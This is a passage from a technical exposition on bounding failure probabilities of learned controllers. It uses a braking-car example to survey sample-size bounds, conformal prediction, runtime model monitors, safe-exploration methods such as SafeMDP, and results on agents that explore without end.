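Suppose the engineer can tolerate an error of 10⁻⁶ in the failure probability of the braking car. Over 125 steps, this allows an error of 10⁻⁶/125 = 8 × 10⁻⁹ per step. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out an unseen outcome with that probability at 95% confidence takes about 370 million observations of the situation. Measuring a slip probability of about 0.01 to within 8 × 10⁻⁹ takes far more, about 6 × 10¹⁴ observations.

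If the unseen outcome is equally likely in every state, each stop supplies 125 observations, so 370 million observations take about 3 million stops. But 3 million stops without a failure would be enough to show, without a model, that the failure probability is below one in a million. If the outcome's probability may differ from state to state, every state needs its own 370 million observations. An engineer who knows nothing about the plant in advance therefore saves no data by learning a model, at least when there is only one controller to check.

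An engineer who already knows how the tyres behave needs far fewer test stops. Suppose the tyres can only grip or slip, slips are independent, and their probability is the same in every period. After 80 stops with 100 slips in 10,000 periods, the slip probability is at most 1.18% with 95% confidence. The car that always brakes fully can tolerate 12 slips, and at this slip probability the chance of 13 or more in 125 periods is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. These 80 stops therefore give a stronger result than the 3 million stops did earlier. The general bound would be useless here because an error of 0.0018 per period adds up to 0.22 over the run.

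These assumptions can easily be wrong. Suppose the whole road is icy on one stop in a thousand, and the tyres slip in 30% of periods during that stop. The car then travels about 11 metres further than on a dry road and nearly always hits the obstacle. The true failure probability is about one in a thousand rather than four in a billion, although the average slip rate has hardly changed. There is a 92% chance that none of the 80 stops is on an icy road.

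### A deterministic plant with an uncertain model

On a dry road with exact sensors, one simulated run shows whether the car stops in time from a known starting state. If the engineer doesn't know the brakes' exact strength, one run gives the outcome only for the strength it assumes. In simulation, the car stops in time if it brakes at 8 m/s² and crashes if it brakes at 6.5 m/s², but the engineer still doesn't know which value matches the real car.

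When the controller always brakes fully, the weakest possible brakes are the worst case, so one simulation with them is enough. A learned controller may respond to weak brakes in a way that makes some intermediate strength the most dangerous. If the car's mass, brake strength, brake delay, tyre grip and the slope of the road are all uncertain, and the engineer tries 100 values of each, there are 10¹⁰ candidate models. Simulating them at 1.25 milliseconds each takes 145 days and still leaves the values in between untested.

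An unknown constant can be treated as an extra state variable that never changes, so the methods that follow a set of starting states also apply here, although this adds dimensions. Sampling candidate models at random takes less computation, but the result, like any average over scenarios, can hide the one car in a thousand that crashes at every such stop because its brakes are too weak.

The Tε bound does not help with small errors in a deterministic model. If the model predicts a gap of 20.000 metres and the true gap is 20.001, the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the model gives probability 1 to a state the car never enters. The engineer instead has to measure the error in metres and know how much the loop amplifies it, as with a safety margin for noise. An error of one millimetre per step adds up to 12.5 centimetres over 125 steps, or to almost 9 metres if the loop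 amplifies every deviation by 5 per cent per step.

### Known dynamics, unknown noise

Engineers sometimes know the physics well but not how often each disturbance occurs. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) address this case in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the procedure gives a correct bound with a chosen confidence. They assume that engineers know how a state and a disturbance determine the next state, know the disturbance's range, and can collect independent samples of the disturbance. Every part of the range must also have positive probability.

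The method first looks for a refuge, a set of safe states that the system never leaves under any disturbance within the range. For the braking car, standing still in front of the obstacle is such a refuge. Finding one requires only the dynamics and the disturbance range. The method then uses the samples to bound the probability of reaching the refuge safely.

For this, the method fits a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe region. For every sampled disturbance, h must grow by at least a factor γ > 1 per step until the system enters the refuge. Since h cannot exceed some maximum H, a run that starts with h = β and keeps growing must arrive within

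K = ⌊log(H/β) / log γ⌋ + 1 steps.

With confidence 1 − δ, a fresh disturbance violates the growth condition with probability at most ε in any state the method certifies. The system therefore reaches the refuge and stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. This bound does not shrink over time, because there is no further risk after arrival.

Wu and colleagues also prove that such a guarantee is impossible unless the safe region contains a refuge. Without one, the system eventually leaves the region with probability 1 from every starting state. This is because some sequence of disturbances leads out of the region from any state, and a run that never ends eventually includes such a sequence.

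They tested the method on nine systems with a confidence of 99.9%. Three of the results, averaged over three repetitions, show what share of the safe region each approach could certify:

| System | Refuge alone | Growth required for every disturbance | Safe forever with probability ≥ 0.8 | Safe forever with probability ≥ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two variables, noise stronger far from the centre | 10.0% | 10.0% | 42.8% | 74.2% |
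| predator and prey populations | 66.9% | 78.6% | 88.9% | 92.2% |
| six variables | 6.5% | 6.5% | 19.1% | 72.5% |

In the first system the refuge was already as large as possible, so a worst-case analysis could not enlarge it, but the samples showed that most states outside it were also fairly safe. From one starting point, the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever was 0.94. An earlier method for limited horizons loses 3 per cent of its bound at every step, so less than 5 per cent of the bound remains after 100 steps.

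These probabilities are far below what a car needs. To keep the total risk below one in a million over K = 10 steps, ε must be about 10⁻⁷. The required number of samples is (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m), where m is the number of adjustable coefficients. For 16 coefficients and the same confidence, that is about 460 million samples. The implementation also requires polynomial dynamics. A loop containing a ReLU network is not polynomial, so the engineer would have to approximate the network and bound the error.

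The disturbance's range has to come from physics or design limits rather than from samples, because the largest disturbance in a sample may be well below the largest possible one. A pothole deeper than the assumed limit can push the system out of its refuge, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Known states, unknown probabilities

In other cases, engineers can list the states and possible transitions but don't know the probabilities. The model is a Markov decision process, in which each action in each state leads to the next states with fixed probabilities. A common approach is to sample transitions, compute an interval for each probability, and work backwards from the failure states using the least favourable values in the intervals. If the bounds on the failure probability are too far apart, the program collects more samples and repeats the calculation.

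Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that most published versions of this loop are statistically wrong. A program that computes an ordinary 95% interval after every batch and stops when the interval is narrow enough makes the same mistake as an engineer who extends a test after seeing a failure. For common kinds of interval, they prove that some transition probabilities are certain to fall outside the interval eventually if sampling continues forever. They identify six earlier works whose correctness proofs fail for this reason.

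Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at the same time with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the sampling lasts. One way to build it resembles betting. For each candidate value q of the slip probability, the program keeps an imaginary stake that starts at 1. Before each observation it predicts the chance of a slip from the data so far. Afterwards it multiplies the stake by

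(predicted probability of what happened) / (probability of what happened according to q).

If q is the true value, the stake stays at 1 on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, by the same argument that supports supermartingale certificates. The program discards every q whose stake exceeds 1/δ, and the remaining values form the interval.

Suppose the tyres grip in 2,995 periods in a row. A single planned test then shows with 95% confidence that the slip probability is below 0.1%. In one version of the betting method, the stake for q after n periods of grip is 1/((n + 1)(1 − q)ⁿ), which gives an upper limit of 0.37%. This limit is almost four times as high, but the engineer can stop testing at any time.

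The method still needs far fewer samples than earlier correct ones, which divided the permitted error among the repeated calculations and treated them as separate experiments. On standard test models, the best new method needed on average 1.3 times as many samples as the fastest method for each model, while the earlier correct method needed 50 times as many. Part of the gain comes from bounding the average value of the next state directly, without first bounding every transition probability.

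The methods above are for systems in which actions still have to be chosen. Kueffner and colleagues point out that in a Markov chain, where no choices remain, one can sample whole runs instead of learning the transitions. This is usually better for a finished controller with a fixed horizon. Learning the transitions is worthwhile if engineers want to compare many controllers using the same data, or if the requirement has no time limit.

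### Why finite data cannot show that a system never fails

Kueffner and colleagues use a coin toss to explain why no amount of sampling can determine a probability over an unlimited horizon without further assumptions. If a coin is tossed forever, the probability that it ever lands heads is 1 if heads has any chance at all, and 0 otherwise. Both answers are still possible after a million tails in a row.

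Similarly, a car that has made a million clean stops may have a failure probability per stop of zero or one in a billion, and the data would almost certainly look the same. The difference is negligible over the next 125 control periods, but over an endless series of stops, the one-in-a-billion probability makes failure certain. The Tε bound limits the effect of a small error in a probability over a fixed horizon, but it becomes useless as T grows without limit.

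Yang, Littman and Carbin proved a general version of this for requirements in linear temporal logic. A learning program can guarantee a nearly optimal policy, with a chosen confidence and a predictable amount of data, only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run meets the requirement. This condition holds for "no collision within 125 steps" but not for "never a collision" or "eventually reach the goal".

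One way to rule out unobserved transitions is to assume a lower limit on every nonzero transition probability. If no possible transition has a probability below 0.001, an engineer can rule out a particular transition with 95% confidence after 2,995 observations without it. After enough observations in every state, the engineer knows which transitions exist and can tell which states the system can reach. The assumption is unnecessary if the engineer knows the possible transitions from the start, or knows the range of disturbances, as Wu and colleagues require.

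Assuming a lower limit is hard to justify in a safety case because the faults that matter most are rare. A limit of 0.001 excludes a sensor failure that happens once in a billion periods, and a limit low enough to include it requires billions of observations in each state. The assumption is more convincing for a designed system, such as a communication protocol that makes random choices with known minimum probabilities, than for road traffic.

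### Unknown dynamics

If engineers don't know the dynamics at all, they can train a second network to predict the system's motion and then measure how wrong its predictions are. Conformal prediction turns these measurements into a guarantee. Suppose a network predicts where the car will stop, and the engineers record the size of its error in 99 stops. If the next stop comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked by size. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error. This guarantee holds for any network and any distribution.

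*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives the minimum number of calibration runs for a useful bound as (1 − δ)/δ, where δ is the permitted probability that the error exceeds the bound. That is 19 runs for δ = 5% and 999,999 runs for one in a million, so bounding rare failures takes many runs here too.

They also explain that the 95% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With 99 runs, the true figure for a given set typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points, and with 999 runs by about 0.7. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident that a given set gives at least 95% can choose a larger error bound. With 1,000 runs, a simple correction moves the bound from about the 95th percentile of the recorded errors to about the 98.9th.

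The guarantee is also an average over situations. If only one stop in 20 is icy, it can hold even when the predictions are wrong on every icy road, as long as they are good on every dry one. A separate guarantee for every input is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, combine conformal prediction with the method of following sets of states:

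1. Train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. Run the policy 1,000 times on the real system, compare each run with the network's prediction from the same start, and choose error bounds that should contain the whole of a new run with probability 90%.
3. For 2,000 new starting states, predict the run, widen it by the error bounds, and count how many widened runs avoid every unsafe state.

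If v of the N starting states pass, the theorem gives

safety probability ≥ (v/N − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ).

The square root accounts for the limited number of starting states, α = 0.1 is the permitted probability that a run leaves its error bounds, and δ = 0.05 is the permitted error in the count. With these settings, the method can prove a safety probability of at most about 83%, even if all 2,000 starting states pass.

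Ma and colleagues' method produced longer guarantees than five competing training methods in several tests. For a cart balancing a pole, it gave a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, while none of the competitors gave one beyond 20 steps, or one second. In some drone tests, two competitors matched its guarantees, but only because their drones had learned to stay almost in place and so earned very little reward. Ma and colleagues train the policy and the predictor with verification in mind, which probably explains much of the advantage. They assume that the sensors measure the complete state.

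The theorem assumes that the 90% holds separately for every starting state, which ordinary conformal prediction does not guarantee. A simpler argument avoids this assumption by adding the probabilities of the two kinds of failure. If all 2,000 starts pass the check, then with 95% confidence at most about 3% of all starts would fail it. At most 10% of runs leave their error bounds on average, so at least 87% of runs are safe.

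Both figures are modest for the amount of data. If all 1,000 calibration runs had been safe, the zero-failure rule would have put the failure probability below 0.3% with 95% confidence, without a prediction network. Counting failures is the stronger test of a finished policy over a fixed horizon. The prediction network is more useful during training, where it shows from which starting points and at which steps the policy comes close to danger.

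### Detecting that the model no longer fits

An engineer who cannot prove that a model is right can still monitor whether the running system's measurements agree with it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) prove a model safe and derive from it a condition that any two successive measurements must meet. While the measurements meet this condition, the learning program chooses only actions that the proof covers, and the proof applies. If the measurements violate the condition, the system is no longer behaving as the model describes, and the proof no longer guarantees safety.

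For the braking car, the model predicts that full braking lowers the speed by 0.16 m/s per period. With worn brakes, the drop is 0.13 m/s. If the speed sensor is accurate to within 0.01 m/s, the difference is clear after two periods, or 40 milliseconds.

In this example the discovery comes too late, because the car needs 30.8 metres to stop and had only 30 when it started to brake. A monitor detects that a proof no longer applies, but it cannot supply a safe action. Detecting the departure earlier helps. If a previous hard stop had revealed the worn brakes, driving at 19.7 m/s instead of 20 would have been enough to stop in time.

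An error in a modelled probability is harder to detect, because no single slip contradicts a model in which tyres slip 1% of the time. If the true rate rises to 2%, the chance of 13 or more slips in one stop rises from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 3,000 times as high. A betting test that compares the two rates, with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, needs about 765 periods of braking on average to detect the change, or roughly six full stops. With a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it needs about 28 stops. The test therefore has little chance of detecting the change within a single emergency stop.

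Other monitors predict whether the current run is heading for a violation. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, argue that even a system verified to be safe with 99% probability needs such a monitor, because the current run may be among the unsafe 1%. Their monitor observes the beginning of a run, predicts the rest with a neural network, and calculates the margin by which the predicted run meets the requirement. Calibration runs show how much the predictions tend to overestimate this margin. If the monitor predicts that a car will stop 80 centimetres short of an obstacle, and with 95% probability its predictions are at most 50 centimetres too optimistic, the engineer can expect a safe stop with at least 95% probability.

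The 95% figure again applies to runs on average, not specifically to runs that began the way the monitor has just observed. The monitor also needs calibration runs from the distribution the system encounters in use, so it has the same weakness as the bounds it supplements.

### When conditions change

Every bound from sampled runs depends on the runs coming from the right distribution. In conformal prediction, the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking only if the next run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs. If the engineer calibrates the predictions in summer and the car drives in winter, the next error may be larger than all 99 earlier ones, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds. Lindemann and colleagues name the difference between simulation and reality as a typical cause of such a mismatch in their survey. More runs under the old conditions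 do not help, since they only describe those conditions more precisely.

The failure probability can rise by at most η, the total variation distance between the distributions of whole runs in testing and in use. This follows from the argument that compares two runs side by side. The limit is rarely useful for a car, because a shift that affects one stop in a hundred allows an increase of 0.01, which is 10,000 times a bound of one in a million.

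It is often better to limit the ratio between how common each kind of stop is in use and how common it was in the test. If this ratio is never more than r, the failure probability in use is at most r times as high as in the test. Suppose one test stop in a thousand was on ice, but one winter stop in ten is on ice. If conditions are otherwise the same, r is 100, and a bound of one in a million becomes one in 10,000. If the test included no icy stops, no finite r exists, so this method gives no bound. If the system will be used in winter, engineers should therefore test a larger share of icy stops than occurs over the year, and correct the estimate with importance weights.

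A new version of the controller can change the conditions as much as the weather does. A car that brakes later spends more time at high speed close to obstacles, where the old runs contain little data and the prediction network may be inaccurate. The error bounds from the old controller's runs then no longer apply. Ma and colleagues therefore collect new runs with the latest policy in every round of training.

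## Bounding risk while the controller explores

Collecting the data for a risk bound can itself cause an accident. A controller that learns on the real plant has to explore, which means trying actions whose effects are still unknown. Suppose a braking network always starts full braking 30 metres from the obstacle and stops with 5 metres to spare. Braking later might save time, but nobody has tried it on this car, and the first attempt could end in a crash.

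### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose two worlds differ only in the effect of one untried action, which never causes a crash in the harmless world but causes one with probability q each time it is tried in the dangerous world. Until the learner tries the action, its observations are the same in both worlds, so it cannot tell which one it is in. Trying the action even once means accepting a crash probability of q in the dangerous world.

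Repeated trials do not solve the problem, because the two worlds produce the same observations until a crash. Suppose a test procedure always approves the action in the harmless world and wrongly approves it in the dangerous world with probability at most 5%. In the dangerous world, any run of the procedure without a crash looks like a run in the harmless world, so it ends in approval. Since at most 5% of runs there can end in approval, at least 95% must include a crash.

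If the procedure rejects a harmless action with probability at most β and approves a dangerous one with probability at most δ, it crashes in the dangerous world with probability at least 1 − β − δ. This bound holds for every q, and a smaller q only makes the test longer.

Without prior knowledge, no procedure can both approve the action and keep the crash probability low in every possible world. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call it impossible to keep every visited state safe without knowing anything about safety beforehand. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, reach the same conclusion for systems with continuous states and actions.

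A learner can avoid crashing by never trying to brake later, but it then gives up braking later even when that would be harmless. An engineer can also make crashes less damaging by testing against a foam obstacle. If only one world in a thousand is dangerous, a test that always crashes there has an overall crash probability of one in a thousand, although that figure is itself prior knowledge. The argument also assumes that a crash is the only observable difference between the worlds. It no longer holds if some fact rules out the dangerous world or reveals it before the crash.

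### A known way back to safety

A learner with a verified fallback controller can try any action that is sure to leave the system inside the recovery region. The braking car travels at most 40 centimetres in one control period. With 5 metres to spare on a dry road, it can try any brake setting for one period and then brake fully, provided the engineer knows that no setting speeds the car up or damages the brakes. The fallback controller can't protect against an untested command that might disable the brakes, because it takes over only after the command has run.

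*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) extends this idea to several steps. The computer plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first one, and then plans again. A statistical model predicts a range of possible states for each step. All these states must be safe, and the last range must lie inside a region where a known controller keeps the system safe. If the computer finds no new plan at the next step, it can follow the rest of the old one and then hand over to the known controller. A safe action is therefore always available as long as the true states stay within the predicted ranges.

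### Smoothness

Similar actions also have similar effects. Suppose the car currently stops with a margin of 5 metres, and the engineer knows that this margin shrinks by at most 1.5 metres for each metre of later braking. Braking 3 metres later then leaves at least 5 − 3 × 1.5 = 0.5 metres, so the engineer can tell it is safe without a trial. Braking 4 metres later could overshoot by up to a metre, so it is not yet allowed.

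The car can now brake 3 metres later and measure the result. If each metre of delay actually reduces the margin by one metre, 2 metres remain. The same rule then allows braking another 1.3 metres later, since 2 − 1.3 × 1.5 = 0.05. That trial leaves 0.7 metres, which allows another 0.4. The learner approaches the limit of 5 metres but never crosses it.

The trial's safety depends on the figure of 1.5. If the road is wetter close to the obstacle and each metre of delay there reduces the margin by 2 metres, the permitted trial overshoots by a metre. Earlier stops cannot rule this out, because they show how steeply the margin changes only where the car has already braked. The controller must also be smooth, so Berkenkamp and colleagues restrict their policies to ensure this. The contrived network that stops braking near 19.005 m/s changes its output so abruptly that no useful limit would hold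 for it.

Turchetta and colleagues combine such a limit with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. After a few measurements, it gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for every point, and the standard deviation is small near the measurements and large far from them. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, uses this to find a lower bound l(s′) on the safety of a state s′ that it already considers safe. It considers another state s safe if

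l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h,

where L limits how fast safety can change, d is the distance between the states and h is the required level. In the braking example, these are 5 − 1.5 × 3 ≥ 0. Before the algorithm visits a state, it also requires a safe path there and a safe path back. Among the states that could enlarge the safe region, it measures the one it is most uncertain about.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never visits an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, finds the whole safely reachable region up to a chosen accuracy. They assume a safe starting set, deterministic movements known in advance, and a known limit on how irregular the safety function can be.

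SafeMDP was tested on a simulated rover, using height maps of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees but started without data on where the steeper slopes were. In 525 iterations it explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. With a version of SafeMDP that did not check for a safe way back, the rover soon got stuck, and with random exploration it attempted an unsafe move.

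However, this test used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires, about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the prediction. Under the model, a state whose interval just reaches the safety threshold has about an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe. Turchetta and colleagues explain that guaranteeing safety over many steps makes the rover very cautious, because each step beyond the known safe area uses up part of the permitted failure probability. Setting the safety threshold at 25 degrees instead of 30 gave the rover some extra protection.

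### Learning unknown dynamics safely

Berkenkamp and colleagues apply the idea to systems whose dynamics are deterministic but partly unknown. They start with a controller that is safe in a small region and a Lyapunov function whose value must fall at every step. If the value is 10 in the current state and the model predicts 9.2 after an untried action, with an uncertainty of 0.5, the next value is at most 9.7. If the gaps between grid points require an allowance of 0.2, that bound must be below 9.8, so the action passes. With an uncertainty of 1 it would fail, and the learner would first have to collect data nearby. As the uncertainty shrinks, more states pass and the safe region grows.

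In one test, a neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too small a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the region that the method could show to be safe had grown considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen. The safety calculation covers a grid of states, so it quickly becomes too large as state variables are added. But it has no deadline, because the system can keep using the last safe controller while it computes the next one.

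The intervals in this test were also valid only for single states, not for the whole learning process. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) obtains its guarantee over a horizon by adding the failure probabilities of all the steps. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, they exceed a limit of two standard deviations in one direction with probability 2.3% at each step, and over 125 steps these probabilities add up to more than 100%. Keeping the total below one in a million requires a limit of about 5.7 standard deviations at each step. When no action meets the safety condition, the paper's algorithm can relax the condition at a penalty, so the computer always has an action to carry out. The guarantee does not cover the steps at which the condition was relaxed.

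Other recent methods differ mainly in how they use the model:

- *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) lets the network explore and switches to a backup controller only when necessary. It needs a backup controller, a region that this controller never leaves, smooth dynamics and a well-calibrated model.
- *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws many possible versions of the dynamics from the Gaussian process and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. With enough versions, at least one is probably close to the truth. The number needed for a formal guarantee can be large, and the experiments used far fewer.
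- *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) plans ahead as Koller and colleagues do, and chooses the safe plan that passes through the most uncertain states. It replaces the full Gaussian process with a faster approximation, which matters in a short control period because the full calculation slows down as data accumulate.

The conformal method of Ma and colleagues requires no smoothness assumption. But its guarantee comes from runs of the policy on the real system and does not cover those runs, so someone still has to accept the risk of making them, as the two-world argument implies.

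### Simulators and warning signs

*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (El Mabsout, 2022) names the danger of exploration as one reason developers often train controllers in simulation, where crashes do no damage. The simulator then serves as the prior knowledge, and if it omits a hazard, an action that is safe in simulation can cause a crash on the real system.

Training can make small errors in a simulator more serious. If the reward favours late braking, a network may learn to wait twelve control periods before braking, which leaves 20 centimetres to spare when the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s². On a real car that brakes at 7.9 m/s², the same network hits the obstacle at more than 1 m/s. Developers often correct for such differences by continuing to train on the real system, but the controller is then exploring again, and this needs its own safeguards.

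Warning signs help if they appear before the harm. In the braking example, the car measures its margin shrinking from 2 metres to 0.7 before it touches anything. Tyre slip is another warning sign, because the engineer can estimate the slip rate from stops that all end safely.

How much a warning helps depends on how often it comes before the crash. Suppose an unsafe action causes a visible skid ten times as often as a crash, and the learner abandons the action at the first skid. The probability that a crash comes first is 1/11, or about 9%, compared with 95% in the test without warnings. If skids are a thousand times as common as crashes, the probability is about 0.1%. But the engineer has to know this ratio beforehand, and some faults give no warning.

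Fulton and Platzer also use their model monitor as a warning signal. Once it detects a mismatch between the model and the system, their learner may try unverified actions, and its reward depends on how far the system is from behaviour the model describes. In preliminary experiments with a simple cruise-control system, this reduced the number of unsafe states, but the method offers no guarantee.

### Learning from unsafe events

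If some damage is acceptable, the learner can find the unsafe actions by trying them. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among K actions and sees after each choice whether there was damage. In the strictest version, an action is unsafe if it can ever cause damage, so the learner permanently discards an action the first time it does. The learner never discards a safe action, and it discards each unsafe one after exactly one damaging event.

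Castellano and colleagues call the number of times the learner uses unsafe actions its exposure. An action that causes damage with probability μ takes 1/μ uses on average to do so, so the expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/μ over the unsafe actions. For three actions with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001, this bound is 2 + 10 + 1,000 = 1,012 uses. The learner eventually suffers three damaging events, but the action least likely to cause damage accounts for nearly all the exposure.

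Finding all the unsafe actions takes longer, because the learner also spends time on safe ones. If it chooses evenly among ten remaining candidates, and three of them each cause damage with probability 0.001, it needs (10/3 + 9/2 + 8/1) × 1,000, or about 15,800 trials, on average. The paper's simplified formula gives only 12,700, because it replaces 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 with ln 4, which is smaller. The expected time is still finite, as the paper concludes.

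The certainty in the paper's title means that the learner eventually finds every unsafe action, but not that it can determine when it has found them all. After 15,800 trials, a fourth action with a damage probability of one in a million would most likely still be among the candidates. This fits the two-world argument, and Castellano and colleagues say that unsafe events during training are unavoidable in their approach.

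The strict definition would also discard every way of driving on ice. A second version of the method therefore tolerates a damage probability of up to μ and applies a sequential test to each action. The engineer chooses a gap ε and a tolerance α. If an action's damage probability is below μ − ε, the test wrongly discards it with probability at most α. For an action just above the limit μ, detection takes roughly

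ln(1/α) / [μ · ln(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ) · ln((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε))]

uses. With μ = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and α = 0.05, this is about 145 uses and 14 or 15 damaging events. Increasing ε to 0.09 reduces it to about 21 uses and two events, but the protection against wrong rejection then covers only actions with a damage probability below 1%. Raising α also shortens the exposure, at the price of losing more good actions. An engineer therefore cannot have quick detection, a low exposure and a full set of safe actions all at once when the damage is random.

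Damage may also appear only several steps after the action that caused it. For a system with a finite list of states, Castellano and colleagues mark a combination of state and action as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state in which every action is unsafe. The number of samples needed to find all unsafe combinations is at most about

(D + 1) · (N/ρ) · ln(N + 1)

on average, where N is the number of combinations, D is the longest delay before damage can appear, and ρ is the lowest probability of any possible transition. For a braking model with 40,000 combinations, a delay of 125 steps and ρ = 0.01, this is about 5 billion samples. They admit that the bound is loose. The method also assumes that the learner can start from any state at will, which is realistic in a simulator but not for a car on the road.

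In one experiment, a simulated robot first spent two million episodes learning which moves could lead to a collision. A second learner then used this knowledge to reach a goal, and succeeded in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. An ordinary learner reached the goal in 49 of 100 runs after 50,000 episodes. The comparison shows that safety knowledge is useful, but it doesn't count the two million episodes spent acquiring it.

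### One trial or thousands

In a deterministic plant, one trial shows what an action does in a given state. In a random plant, harm can stay hidden for a long time:

| Probability of harm per trial | Average number of trials until the first harm | Clean trials needed to rule it out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (deterministic) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 3.0 million |

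An action that causes harm with probability 0.001 has about a 90% chance of causing none in 100 trials. A learner may therefore rely on it long before the first accident.

Exploration takes fewer trials in a deterministic system because one trial shows what an action does in a given state, but that trial may itself end in a crash. Each trial also covers only one state and action, so a braking model with 10,000 cells and four actions needs 40,000 trials unless smoothness lets the learner apply one result to nearby states. Deterministic methods such as SafeMDP therefore rely on smoothness too.

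Yip and Herbert (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, criticise existing exploration methods for often ignoring chance events, such as a rover skidding on an unfamiliar surface. They use a Gaussian process to learn how safe different states are while the robot moves, and give probabilistic bounds on safety violations. The Gaussian process shortens the search if risk varies smoothly from place to place, but it does not help with a rare fault unrelated to anything the robot has measured.

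### Agents that explore without end

So far, exploration could stop once the learner had found a good policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) ask what happens if it never stops in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer program can describe, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still possible from its current position. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes such an agent, called Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more.

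Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, an asymptotically optimal agent either causes any given event or loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself, which they call "incapacitated". They assume that the true environment never offers the agent nearly maximal rewards forever. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that become optimal only on average over time.

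The proof uses an optimistic version of the two worlds. Suppose the agent has tried some sequence of actions a hundred times and never tries it again. In another possible world, identical so far, the 101st attempt brings maximal reward forever. An agent that must become optimal in every world therefore has to try again, and the same reasoning applies after every later attempt. It ends up trying every sequence of actions infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these sequences has at least a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the agent on each attempt, the probability of destruction is at least 95% after three million attempts, and destruction is certain in the long run.

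The theorem does not say when this will happen, and it does not apply to a braking network whose training ends after a fixed number of runs. A controller behind a reliable safety filter may count as incapacitated because it can no longer reach a crash, which is what the engineer of a braking system wants. The result is a more serious problem for theories of learning that assume the agent can reach any state from any other. That assumption makes every mistake reversible, so methods that rely on it may fail badly when some mistakes are irreversible.

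One way to limit the risk is to drop the requirement that the agent eventually act optimally, so that it no longer has to try everything. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1/2, while the second gives 0 at first but may switch permanently to 1 at an unknown time. The agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to this switch ever happening, which makes the second action worth trying immediately. If that action still gives 0 at step 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103. Trying it again then has an expected value of at most about 0.46, less than the certain 0.5, so the agent stops exploring, even though it may miss the higher reward forever.

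Their other solution is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the action. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that the mentor chooses falls to zero. Cohen and colleagues also describe a related result by Kosoy for systems with finitely many fully observable states. Kosoy's agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action in that state. Its total loss compared with the best policy stays finite, as long as the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action.

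Both approaches rely on a mentor who does not cause disasters. A mentor who can recognise dangerous actions could instead veto them, which Cohen and colleagues consider the better solution where possible. But a pilot may never have flown a dangerous manoeuvre only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and may not recognise the danger when the agent proposes it.
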